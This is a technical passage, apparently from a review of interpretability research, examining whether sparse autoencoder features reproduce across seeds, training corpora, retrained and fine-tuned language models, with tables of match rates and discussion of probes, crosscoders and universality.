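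One can also combine several ordinary SAEs. Gadgil and colleagues do this with standard ensemble methods, one of which joins all the dictionaries together. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* describes a more selective method. The researchers pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary on about 2 million tokens. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. On SAEBench, it did slightly better on two measures and slightly worse on two others. As few as four source SAEs gave a pool made up mostly of stable latents, but that still requires four training runs to produce one dictionary.

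### What agreement under a constraint can show

Fixing every decoder column in advance would make all SAE runs agree perfectly, but we would learn nothing about the model from that agreement. So a constraint that raises agreement may be helping the SAEs find structure in the model, or it may be imposing structure of its own.

Agreement between SAEs is stronger evidence about the activations when the SAEs were trained independently. Pooling preserves this evidence because it keeps latents that separate runs had already found. A penalty that pulls two SAEs toward each other during training removes their independence, so a fairer test would train two separate groups of SAEs this way and compare the groups. Archetypal SAEs that share the same archetypes also agree partly by construction, so it would be more informative to derive the archetypes separately for each run, from different samples of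 activations.

As another check, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained TopK SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The stable share collapsed, so the agreement found on the real GPT-2 depends on something the model learned. Any new constraint should have to pass the same test, with agreement collapsing when the weights are random.

Synthetic data can show whether a constraint improves accuracy as well as agreement. When Song and colleagues divided 800 true features into 100 groups that never occurred together, instead of leaving them in one group, agreement rose from 0.62 to 0.67, but similarity to the true features stayed at about 0.74. A constraint might also make every run choose the same dictionary without making that dictionary more accurate. For example, absorption could still leave every SAE with a "starts with S" latent that misses the same words.

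The conference abstract of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* recommends stability as a "practical faithfulness filter and null check". The experiment with random weights supports its use as a null check. Using it as a filter, to keep only the latents that reflect what the model represents, is riskier. When the researchers trained their pooled dictionary further, some latents drifted toward directions that recur less often. Those directions apparently help with reconstruction, but a stability filter would discard them.

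## Changing the data: does the feature appear, and does its label still hold?

SAEs that differ only in their seed all learn from the same text, so they may share features because of the text as well as the model. To test the effect of the text, researchers can keep the model fixed, train a new SAE on other text, and look for the feature in the new dictionary. They can also keep the SAE and check whether a latent still fits its label on text unlike the examples used to find or label it. A feature can fail the first test and pass the second. For example, an SAE trained on encyclopaedia articles may have no latent for refusing a request, while an SAE trained on chats may have one whose label holds in every language.

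### Training the SAE on other text

In a LessWrong post, one researcher compared 73 SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small with different settings. The standard version was a TopK SAE with *k* = 16 and 12,288 latents, trained on the residual stream at layer 8. The researcher matched decoder columns to their nearest neighbours, using a fixed threshold. Where the table gives two figures, the first is for SAEs trained on OpenWebText (web pages) and the second is for those trained on TinyStories (simple children's stories). The Pile and RedPajama are broad text collections.

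| What differs | The two SAEs | Latents matched |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | TinyStories and RedPajama | 6% |
| Training text | TinyStories and the Pile | 11% |
| Training text | OpenWebText and TinyStories | 15% |
| Training text | OpenWebText and RedPajama | 24% |
| Training text | The Pile and RedPajama | 29% |
| Seed | 12,288 latents each | 55% / 56% |
| Seed | 6,144 latents each | 66% / 71% |
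| Seed | 3,072 latents each | 83% / 71% |
| SAE type | TopK and BatchTopK | 54% / 43% |
| SAE type | JumpReLU and BatchTopK | 60% / 45% |
| SAE type | TopK and JumpReLU | 57% / 43% |
| Sparsity | *k* = 16 and *k* = 64 | 43% / 33% |
| Sparsity | *k* = 32 and *k* = 64 | 56% / 43% |
| Sparsity | *k* = 16 and *k* = 32 | 55% / 50% |
| Size | Latents of the 12,288 SAE found in the 3,072 SAE | 26% / 22% |
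| Size | Latents of the 12,288 SAE found in the 6,144 SAE | 39% / 41% |
| Size | Latents of the 6,144 SAE found in the 3,072 SAE | 47% / 43% |
| Size | Latents of the 6,144 SAE found in the 12,288 SAE | 73% / 77% |
| Size | Latents of the 3,072 SAE found in the 12,288 SAE | 89% / 78% |
| Size | Latents of the 3,072 SAE found in the 6,144 SAE | 89% / 80% |

Changing the training text had the largest effect. At the standard size, about 55% of latents had a match after a change of seed, compared with 6% to 29% after a change of text. TinyStories is an extreme case, but even SAEs trained on the Pile and RedPajama shared only about half as many latents as SAEs trained on the same text with two different seeds. The Pile and RedPajama SAEs also started from the same seed, which tends to raise agreement, so changing both text and seed would probably leave even fewer matches.

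The low figures for size are less informative. An SAE with 3,072 latents can provide one-to-one matches for at most a quarter of the latents in an SAE with 12,288, so 26% is about the maximum for that comparison.

The exact percentages deserve little weight because they all come from one small model, and most rest on a single pair of SAEs. The SAEs were probably also still changing when training stopped, since only about 70% of latents matched between 100 million and 400 million training tokens, although the loss had barely moved. Longer training might raise all the figures, but this experiment doesn't show whether it would narrow the gap between changing the text and changing the seed.

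The SAEs reconstructed activations from one another's text reasonably well. The researcher took this as a sign that the features stay the same in combination even when individual latents don't match. This is weak evidence, because the six-latent and nine-latent dictionaries for colored shapes also reconstruct the same activations.

A low match rate also doesn't show whether the missing latents stood for anything important. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, avoided this problem by starting from a direction they had measured in the model without an SAE. This "refusal direction", taken from work by Arditi and colleagues, is the difference between a chat model's average last-token activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Kissane and colleagues computed it for Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small open model, from 64 pairs of requests.

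They then trained two L1 SAEs on that model with identical settings, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens. One SAE learned from the Pile and the other from LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. To test how few latents each SAE needed to represent the refusal direction, they ranked its latents by how much their average activation differed between harmful and harmless requests. They then fitted weights to the decoder columns of the top-ranked latents so that the weighted sum best approximated the refusal direction. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to approximate the direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE did.

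This would have been hard to predict from standard reconstruction scores. On chat text, the chat SAE explained 81% of the variance and the Pile SAE 75%. On the Pile, the chat SAE explained 74% and the Pile SAE 81%. Someone who saw only those numbers might reasonably use the Pile SAE to study refusals. Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE on each dataset, so we can't tell how much their result would change with another seed, though a gap this wide is unlikely to come from the seed alone.

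Makelov and colleagues studied a task in which GPT-2 Small completes sentences about Mary and John. They trained some SAEs on activations from those sentences and others on activations from OpenWebText, a dataset of general text. As a baseline, they built a dictionary from labels, with one vector for each name in each role and one for each order of the names. Each vector was the average activation on sentences with that property, minus the overall average.

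The researchers replaced activations at key points in the model with each dictionary's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name survived. L1 SAEs preserved it well when trained on the task sentences, but not when trained on OpenWebText. The OpenWebText SAEs were also worse at editing one property, such as a name, by swapping a couple of latents. On this editing test, even the task-trained L1 SAEs fell well short of the labelled dictionary, though task-trained TopK SAEs came close to it.

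The OpenWebText SAEs still contained latents with clear meanings for the task, such as ones that fired almost exactly when a particular name was present. Someone looking only for interpretable latents would have found these and missed that the reconstruction left out much of what the model needed to predict the right name.

### Does a latent fire wherever its label applies?

Researchers label a latent from text on which it fires, so they can't tell from that text where it should have fired but didn't. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures these omissions using a latent's sensitivity, which is the probability that it fires on text similar to its activating examples.

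For each latent, they collected 15 short activating examples from 2 million tokens of text and gave them to GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating tokens marked. The language model wrote ten new passages with the same properties, and the latent's sensitivity was the fraction on which it fired. They left out any written label because one that was too broad would produce passages on which the latent was never likely to fire, which would lower its sensitivity score even though the fault was in the label.

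In a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the latents tested had a label score of at least 0.9. Most of these fired on more than half of the new passages, but 82 fired on half or fewer, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Tian and colleagues describe this as many interpretable features with poor sensitivity, though 82 is only 6% of the group. Someone choosing a latent can't rely much on the label score to avoid that 6%, since its correlation with sensitivity was only 0.24.

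A latent could also score badly because the new passages were poor imitations. To test this, human judges compared passages with a latent's real examples without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. Only one of the 62 failed passages seemed unrelated.

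Some failures may still be artefacts of the test. Eight latents with label scores above 0.9 fired on none of their new passages. For three of them, this may be because the relevant words came at the very beginning of the passages, with no context before them.

Low sensitivity may mean that the latent has gaps, like the "starts with S" latent that stays off for "short", or that it follows a consistent but narrower rule that neither the language model nor the human judges could see in 15 examples. The label is unreliable on new text in both cases, but the latent itself is a poor match for a natural property only in the first.

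Sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider. Average sensitivity in Gemma Scope ranged from 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents and from 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Sensitivity also fell with width in all seven types of SAE in a separate collection, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. At a fixed width, SAEs with more active latents per token had higher sensitivity.

These averages leave out many latents. Tian and colleagues excluded any latent with fewer than 15 activating examples, and any that stopped firing on more than a tenth of its examples when those examples were cut to short snippets. This removed 51% of the latents they examined at the smallest Gemma Scope width and 79% at the largest. In the separate collection of 112 smaller SAEs, the snippet rule raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. The published averages therefore describe fairly common latents that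 need little context, and rare or context-dependent ones may behave differently.

The cause of the decline is unknown. Latents in wider SAEs fire less often, but the decline remained when the results were reweighted to give every SAE the same mix of firing frequencies. Absorption may be only part of the explanation. It is also more common in wider and sparser SAEs, but sensitivity fell with width even in Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes together to reduce problems such as absorption.

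### Detecting a concept on unfamiliar text

Generated passages stay close to the examples they imitate, so a harder test is to pick a latent that detects a concept in one dataset and try it on a different kind of data. The usual baseline is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations without an SAE. The probe learns a weight for every dimension from labelled examples, so it should beat a single latent on data like its training set. Advocates of SAEs hoped that latents would match or beat probes on unfamiliar data, because a probe might rely on patterns that happen to hold only in its training examples.

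In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested this with "answerability", or whether a question can be answered from the information available. They searched Gemma Scope SAEs with 131,000 latents for the latents that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions in 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of passages with questions about them. At layer 31, the best latents classified about 80% of questions correctly, and the linear probe about 90%. Luck can't explain the latents' result, since the best of 131,000 random guessers would get only about 55% on 2,000 balanced examples.

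On other datasets, the ranking changed from one to the next:

- On equations with or without an undefined variable, the probe and several of the latents did well.
- On another set of passages with questions, a few of the top latents matched the probe.
- On questions about people who were either famous or invented, the probe did badly, while a few latents did fairly well.
- On yes/no questions about a passage, the latents did badly.

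Combining several latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but not on the other datasets. Starting the search from the yes/no questions instead of SQuAD often made results on the other sets considerably worse.

At layer 20, the SAE did contain better latents for the equations, the famous people and the yes/no questions, but the search on SQuAD hadn't selected them. Heindrich and colleagues rightly conclude that the standard search for latents can fail even when good ones exist. But a latent that does well on one dataset need not represent answerability. A latent for famous names could correctly classify the questions about people, and one for repeated letters could do the same for the equations. The results therefore don't establish that the SAE or the model has a single feature for answerability.

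Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, chose the more practical task of detecting users who intend harm. They used an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The training data combined harmful and harmless requests with several jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. The unfamiliar test data used other requests and two jailbreaks that the classifiers had not seen. It also included harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as a request to list synonyms for the words in a harmful passage.

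The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar data. No single latent could fit the training data well, but a classifier using about 20 latents could. It also worked on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar data. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than the one trained on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

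The comparison slightly favoured the probe because, while preparing the data, the team used SAE latents to find formatting differences between the harmful and harmless requests, then removed those differences. Otherwise, the probe might have learned them and then failed on new data. The team think they could eventually have found the differences without an SAE.

The largest comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar result. It tested classifiers built on SAE latents against simple baselines in several difficult settings. Eight tasks used altered test examples, such as translated text or text with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. On these tasks, logistic regression on the model's activations, a form of linear probe, generalised better than a single latent from a 131,000-latent SAE. In a companion post, *Takeaways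 From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers describe their results as "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, disputes what such experiments show about SAEs. He argues that even a perfect SAE, with a clear latent for every concept and nothing missing, might not give classifiers that generalise better than ordinary probes. He thinks the experiments test whether a classifier works better when it relies on only a few sensible concepts, and it might not, however good the SAE is. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still matters, because it suggests that the SAE failed to find the right concept or that harmful intent isn't a natural concept for the model.

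Another participant in that discussion expanded on the last possibility. A model might have a concept that nearly always matches what people call harmful intent but differs in unusual cases. A latent that captured the model's concept perfectly would then fail on test data full of unusual cases, while a probe trained on human labels could do better by combining several of the model's concepts. If so, the failures are strong evidence against relying on a latent's human label, but weaker evidence against the claim that the latent captures one of the model's own concepts. The poor results on the SAE's reconstructions are harder to explain this way, because the classifier there could combine everything the SAE had kept.

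### Does the dictionary simply lack room?

Defenders of SAEs have a good argument that the learned features should change with the training text, because a dictionary has limited room and training should fill it with what the text contains. If an SAE trained on web pages has no refusal latent, that may be because refusals are rare on web pages, in which case the missing latent is not evidence about the model. Kissane and colleagues explain their own result this way. They cite earlier work showing that a concept's presence in a dictionary depended on how often it occurred in the training text, and that rarer concepts required larger SAEs.

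A rough calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the model represents features A and B equally well in web and chat text, and leaving a feature out of the SAE's dictionary adds a squared error equal to the square of the feature's strength whenever it occurs. Feature A has strength 2 and occurs on one web token in 100,000, so leaving it out adds an average error of 0.00004 per token. Feature B has strength 1 and occurs on one token in 1,000, so leaving it out adds 0.001. If the SAE has room for one more latent, adding B reduces the error 25 times as much as adding A. In chat text where A occurs on one token in 500 and B is as common as before, leaving out A adds 0.008, so adding A reduces the error eight times as much as adding B.

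The reply is right that a feature missing from one SAE may still be in the model. But then the dictionary can't serve as an inventory of the model, because it lists only what was common enough in one body of text. The reply is also hard to refute, because one can always say that a larger SAE might find the feature.

Lack of space doesn't fully explain why the SAEs detect less well than the probe, either. When Smith and colleagues trained their SAEs further on chat data, they suspected that existing latents were "already taken" and couldn't adapt to new concepts. They reset some latents at random to free up space, and separately added their classifiers' training requests to the SAE's data. Neither change clearly affected detection on unfamiliar text. The measurements were noisy, so a modest benefit may have gone unnoticed, but freeing space was not enough to match the probe.

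An SAE may also use spare capacity for something other than the missing features. In the comments on *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a reader asked what would happen if an SAE were trained only on refusals. The reply was a guess that it would use its extra capacity for narrow combinations of the few concepts available. Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on sentences about Mary and John, and these split one two-way distinction into ten or more latents, which fits the guess. Even if a larger SAE gains a latent for the missing concept, that latent may fire on only some of the concept's instances, because sensitivity falls with width.

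### Separating a missing latent from a missing feature

To tell whether the SAE or the model lacks a feature, researchers need evidence about the model that doesn't come from an SAE. They could start with a linear probe for the property, trained on one kind of text and tested on another. They should run the same procedure on an untrained copy of the model, because a probe can sometimes detect a property from the words alone, even if the model hasn't learned it.

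The next step is to train SAEs of several widths on different text mixtures. The total number of tokens stays fixed, while the share of text containing the property rises from almost nothing to a large fraction. Each combination of width and mixture needs several seeds, since a latent missing from one run may appear in another. All the SAEs process the same test text, which must contain plenty of examples of the property. Counting how many latents it takes to approximate the probe's direction in each SAE, as Kissane and colleagues did for refusals, avoids having to decide arbitrarily whether any one latent is "the" feature.

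| Linear probe | SAEs | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works much better on the trained model than on the untrained copy | The feature appears once the SAE is wider or the property is more common in its text | The earlier SAEs had no room for it |
| Works much better on the trained model than on the untrained copy | The feature doesn't appear at any width or in any mixture | The model holds the information, but not in a form that this type of SAE can isolate |
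| Works no better on the trained model than on the untrained copy | The feature appears when the property is common in the SAE's text | The latent reflects the text more than anything the model learned |
| Fails on both | The feature doesn't appear at any width or in any mixture | The model probably doesn't represent the property as a direction at that layer |

Researchers would have to remove or change a probe's direction, and check that the model's behaviour changes as expected, to show that the model uses the information the probe finds. The study of refusals comes closest to this design, because it had a direction measured without an SAE and two SAEs that differed only in their training text. Adding more seeds, more widths and intermediate mixtures of web and chat text would show whether the Pile SAE's problem was a lack of capacity.

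## Retraining the model itself

Researchers can directly compare the directions from two SAEs trained on the same model because both describe the same activation space, but a retrained model has its own space. For example, one model with two-dimensional activations might represent "this text is in French" along (1, 0), while a second model, trained on the same text from another seed, represents it along (0, 1). The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0, although they represent the same property. Cosine similarity isn't defined between activation vectors of different sizes, such as those of Pythia-70M, which have 512 numbers, and Pythia-160M, which have 768.

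To get round this, researchers compare when latents fire on the same text, compare how the features in each model lie relative to one another, or train a single dictionary on several models at once. None of these methods removes the disagreement between the SAEs themselves. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, for example, reports an overlap of only 30% between SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B. If someone retrained that model from scratch and a new SAE shared 27% of its features with the old one, this would suggest that retraining the model made hardly any difference, because the overlap was only 30% without retraining. Without that baseline, the 27% would suggest that most features belong to one model only.

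### From matching neurons to universality

Li and colleagues matched the units of separately trained networks in a 2015 study of what they called "convergent learning". In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and colleagues made the general claim, which they called universality, that separately trained models form analogous features and analogous circuits, or groups of connected features that carry out a computation together. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) later compared GPT-2 models trained from different seeds and found that only a small share of neurons recurred, as measured by the correlation of their activations.

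That result may mean that the models learned different things, or that they learned the same things but spread them over their neurons differently, as superposition would allow. SAEs offered a way to tell which, because in the second case features should recur across models more often than neurons do.

### Two one-layer models

Bricken and colleagues made this comparison with two one-layer transformers, each with 512 MLP neurons. The transformers had the same design and training data but different random seeds. The researchers trained an SAE on each, then matched each of the 4,096 latents in the first SAE to the latent in the second whose activations correlated most closely with its own. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the transformers' neurons in the same way.

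The comparison favours the latents somewhat, since each latent had thousands of possible partners and each neuron had 512. A median of 0.72 is also far from a perfect match. Bricken and colleagues suggest that some latents may lack a good partner because the two dictionaries split features differently, or because the transformers really differ. Training a second SAE on the first transformer would help distinguish these explanations.

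They then checked whether latents that fire on the same text also have the same effect. In a one-layer model, each latent directly raises or lowers the score of every possible next token, and these effects are called its logit weights. At first, the effects appeared to match poorly. A latent for Arabic script had an activation correlation of 0.91 with its partner in the other model, but their logit weights had a correlation of only 0.23. Another pair fired on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations such as "@pone.0082392". Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights were negatively correlated.

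The explanation is that a plain correlation over the whole vocabulary counts every token equally, including tens of thousands that hardly matter. Both "pone" latents strongly raise the score of the full stop, which comes next in these citations. Their effects on all other tokens are small and look like interference, which may do little harm because other parts of the model already make those tokens implausible. Bricken and colleagues therefore multiplied each latent's activation by its logit weight for the token that actually came next. By this measure, the similarity of two latents' effects closely matched the similarity of their activations, so latents that fired together across the models were usually helping to predict the same tokens.

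Bricken and colleagues call recurrence across two seeds of one model design the most minimal version of universality one could hope for. To look for a stronger version, they compared their SAE latents with features reported in earlier work. They found latents for base64, hexadecimal numbers and words in capitals, all of which had matching neurons in models designed to make neurons less polysemantic. They also found latents for Australia, Canada and Africa that resemble "region neurons" in a model of images and text, but nothing clearly like that model's emotion neurons. These matches are suggestive at best, because the researchers judged them by description, and among thousands of latents some will resemble almost any list of earlier findings.

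### Comparing the shape of feature sets

Several groups have found that SAE latents for the months of the year lie in a circle, in models including GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The circle's orientation in activation space can differ between models, but January is next to February in each. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested whether features in general keep their relative arrangement across models. Their hypothesis allows individual latents to differ, as long as the whole arrangement in one model is a transformed version of the arrangement in the other.

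They first ran both models on the same web text and gave each latent the partner with the highest activation correlation. They discarded pairs that mainly responded to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose five strongest tokens had no word in common, and pairs in which several latents shared one partner. For the remaining pairs, they compared the decoder vectors in two ways:

- Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each model's set of vectors to its main directions of variation. It then looks for weighted sums of those directions in one model that correlate with weighted sums in the other, and averages the correlations.
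- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between every two latents within each model, then measures whether the two models rank these distances in the same order.

As a baseline, they shuffled the partners at random and recomputed the score. For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA gave 0.70 for the real partners and 0.009 for the shuffled ones. RSA gave 0.195 and 0.0004. Both scores are far above chance, but the RSA score is still low. RSA compares distances, which rotation doesn't change, while SVCCA is also insensitive to a good deal of stretching. The arrangements therefore seem to agree only after some directions have been stretched relative to others.

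Lan and colleagues also compared groups of latents that respond to related words. The next table gives SVCCA scores for layer 3 of Pythia-70M against layer 5 of Pythia-160M, and for layer 12 of Gemma 1 2B against layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B.

| Concept | Pythia, latents | Pythia, real partners | Pythia, shuffled | Gemma, latents | Gemma, real partners | Gemma, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 228 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
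| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 105 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 51 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 36 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

Shuffling within a group keeps the same latents and changes only how they are paired. The gap between the columns therefore means that, for example, the latent for "rage" has a similar position among the emotion latents of both Pythia models. Only the country latents in the Gemma models failed the test, with a p-value of 0.07.

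These scores cover only a selected part of each dictionary. In most comparisons the filters kept 10% to 30% of the pairs, typically about 20%. One filter required the two latents in a pair to share a top word. For Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, the filters kept 7% of the pairs, and the SVCCA score was 0.3. The comparisons also used little text, 22,500 to 30,000 tokens for the Gemma and Pythia models, so a latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens probably could not have been matched.

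The shuffled baseline is also easier to beat than it sounds. Any two models that place words used in similar contexts near each other would beat it, even if they had learned little else. Beating it shows that the pairing carries information about geometry, but not that the two models have the same features.

SAE training quality can change the apparent amount of universality tenfold. When Lan and colleagues trained their own SAEs on 100 million tokens, only 2% to 4% of feature pairs passed the filters, compared with 20% to 30% for publicly available SAEs, some of which were trained on about 8 billion tokens. They attribute the gap to the quality of their own SAEs. Someone who saw only the lower figure could easily have concluded that the models had little in common.

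### Undoing a rotation

If two models arrange their features alike but orient them differently, one could try to find the rotation between them and reverse it. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, did this with nine copies of Pythia-70M trained from different seeds. The procedure starts by running two models on the same batch of text and collecting their activations in two matrices, *X*₁ and *X*₂, with one row per token. It then looks for the orthogonal matrix *R* (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that brings the second set of activations as close as possible to the first:

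minimise ‖X₂R − X₁‖² over all orthogonal R

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. If the singular value decomposition of X₂ᵀX₁ is UΣVᵀ, the best R is UVᵀ. In the example with French, R is a quarter turn that takes (0, 1) to (1, 0). An SAE trained on the first model can then find features in the second model's rotated activations.

Without the rotation, an SAE trained on one seed did worse on another seed's activations than predicting their average. With the rotation, it explained 85% to 99% of the variance at the places tested, within 2.5 percentage points of its performance on its own model. The rotations looked random, since the distance of *R* from the identity matrix was within 0.1% of √(2*d*), the value expected for a random rotation in *d* dimensions (32 for Pythia-70M).

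This strongly supports comparing models up to a rotation, but one result is puzzling. McCann reports that the decoder columns of SAEs from different model seeds matched *before* any rotation, with an average nearest-neighbour similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. A random rotation between the models should destroy such matches, since even 16,384 random directions in 512 dimensions would give an average similarity of at most about 0.19. The matches could arise if the SAEs themselves were trained with the same seed.

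McCann takes the high decoder similarity as typical of the field and cites Bricken and colleagues for values in the high 0.9s. But Bricken and colleagues compared two transformers using activation correlations, with the median of 0.72 given above. McCann is still right to warn more broadly that matching columns are of little use if the dictionary fails when applied to the other model.

Models may also compute differently even when reconstruction after a rotation is good. McCann, an independent researcher, trained a much smaller transformer, with about 104,000 parameters, to track nested brackets, and repeated the training with other seeds. After aligning the copies' weights, he used one copy to predict how much damage removing each component would do in another. The predictions correlated with the measured damage at only 0.52 to 0.69, below the standard of 0.99 he had set in advance. In his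 post *Features of SAEs are universal*, he notes that the result has not been tested in models with 10 billion parameters or more.

### One dictionary for several models

Instead of matching two dictionaries afterwards, researchers can train a single one on both models. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, train an SAE that takes in activations from any one of several models and reconstructs the activations of the others from the same latents. The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, reads all the models at once. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) gives the version for two models, A and B. In the notation used for SAEs above, it is

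z = ReLU(E_A x_A + E_B x_B + c)

x̂_A = D_A z + b_A

x̂_B = D_B z + b_B

Here *x*_A and *x*_B are the two models' activations on the same token. The models share one list of latents, but each latent has a separate decoder vector for each model, so the models can have different coordinates and even different numbers of dimensions. If a latent's vector is long for A and close to zero for B, the latent contributes almost only to the reconstruction of A. Comparing the two lengths therefore separates shared latents from those specific to one model, without any matching rule.

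The sorting can mislead because both models read the same text. Suppose model A represents "French" and model B doesn't, but B represents accented letters with strength 1. If half of the French tokens in the sample contain an accent, the crosscoder can lower its error by having A's "French" latent add 0.5 in B's accent direction, unless another latent already covers accents. The "French" latent would then have a decoder vector of substantial length in both models, even though B has no feature for French.

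*SPARC* (2025) uses a loss that makes this kind of borrowing harder. It first forces the same latents to be active for every model on a given input. It then adds up two kinds of reconstruction error:

loss = Σₛ error(xˢ, Dₛ(zˢ)) + λ Σₛ≠ₜ error(xᵗ, Dₜ(zˢ))

The left sum covers each model's reconstruction from its own latent activations *z*ˢ. The right sum covers the reconstruction of model *t* from latent activations computed on model *s*. If only A could detect a latent, it would be missing from B's latent activations, and the reconstruction of A from B would be worse. The penalty thus favours latents that each model can detect alone.

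A shared dictionary uses the same latents for every model by design, so finding shared latents proves little. The useful evidence is how much worse the dictionary reconstructs activations than separate SAEs of the same size, and whether it works on a model that was not used to train it. To test the latter, researchers could freeze the dictionary and fit only a map from the new model's activations into it. As a control, they could fit the same kind of map to a model with random weights. If the frozen dictionary described that model just as well, the fit would be due to the map rather than to shared features. *SharedSAE* (2026) proposes one feature dictionary for several language models, which makes such a test possible on a larger scale.

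### Fine-tuned models and different corpora

Fine-tuning is the easiest change to study, because the new model starts from the old one's weights and may keep the same activation coordinates. Researchers can apply the base model's SAE directly to the fine-tuned model, but the same method fails badly between models trained from separate seeds. Kissane and colleagues reported in a 2024 post that SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models, and Kutsyk and colleagues examined the same question that year.

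Lan and colleagues compared separately trained SAEs for base and fine-tuned models and also found much in common. At layer 12 of Gemma 1 2B and its instruction-tuned version, the SVCCA score was 0.84, compared with 0.008 for shuffled pairs, and the filters kept about half of the pairs. For Gemma 2 9B and its instruction-tuned version, the filters kept an average of 22% of the pairs, but that average includes comparisons between layers as far apart as 9 and 31. Similarity was highest for layers at about the same depth.

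These results show that an SAE mostly still works after the model is fine-tuned, but they are weaker evidence about the features that fine-tuning was supposed to add or alter. An SAE can reconstruct a chat model's activations fairly well and still need dozens of latents to approximate refusal, as the comparison of web-trained and chat-trained SAEs on one model showed. To find out whether a latent's label still holds after fine-tuning, a user has to test that latent on text where the original and fine-tuned models behave differently.

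Following one latent through fine-tuning also requires choosing a suitable latent. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) studies models trained on preferences between answers, and selects an "anchor" latent for each model family. The anchor must have the highest average activation on content words, excluding template text, and must also be relevant to the preference training, for instance by separating preferred answers from rejected ones. But the paper reports training the SAEs on only 200,000 tokens in batches of 2,048. That is about 98 steps, which is shorter than the 100-step learning-rate warmup. The figure may be a misprint. If it is correct, the SAEs had barely begun to train, and another seed might well give a different anchor.

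There is much less evidence on models trained from scratch on different corpora. In *Extended Abstract for “Linguistic Universals”*, Zhou and Salhan (2025) propose to train models with identical designs and budgets on one language each, fit SAEs to them, and align the latents by activation correlation, but they report no results. Correlation needs matching inputs, and a model trained on Finnish can't sensibly process Spanish text, so the comparison would need translations. Since word order differs between languages, researchers would probably have to correlate activations over whole sentences, losing some detail about individual tokens.

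### Five ways a finding can carry over

Even when the evidence is good, "the second model has the same feature" can mean several things. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compares the situation to psychology, where researchers study a sample of people in order to learn about people in general. Interpretability researchers also study a few models and hope to learn about many, but they rarely say which population they have in mind. He distinguishes five respects in which a mechanism may correspond across models:

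- Functional: some component in each model does the same job.
- Developmental: the component appears at a similar point in training.
- Positional: it sits at a similar depth, either in the same layer or at the same fraction of the way through.
- Relational: it interacts with other components in the same way.
- Configurational: it corresponds to a similar geometric structure in the weights or activations.

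Trott illustrates them with induction heads. An attention head is a component that moves information between tokens. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps the model predict the token that followed it. Induction heads appear in models of many sizes, emerge at similar points in training, tend to sit at similar relative depths, and work with another kind of head that looks back one token.

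Trott tested two of the five respects on previous-token heads, using four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters and nine seeds of each. At 16 points in training, he scored each head by the average share of attention that a token gives to the one just before it. Strong attention to the previous token emerged after roughly 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, in nearly every run. A curve based on the training step alone explained 95% of the variation in the highest score per model. Larger models developed these heads earlier and more steeply, and reached higher scores. The position of the heads varied considerably more, both between seeds and between model sizes. He notes that where a head directs its attention doesn't fully establish what it does.

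The distinction between functional and configurational correspondence applies to SAE latents as well as attention heads. Bricken and colleagues tested functional correspondence by comparing when latents fire and what they predict. Lan and colleagues tested configurational correspondence and found that one model's middle layers resemble another's middle layers. If features vary in position as much as Trott's heads did, a researcher who trains SAEs on layer 6 of both models and finds a feature only in the first should check layers 5 and 7 of the second before calling it absent.

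### The world or the training text

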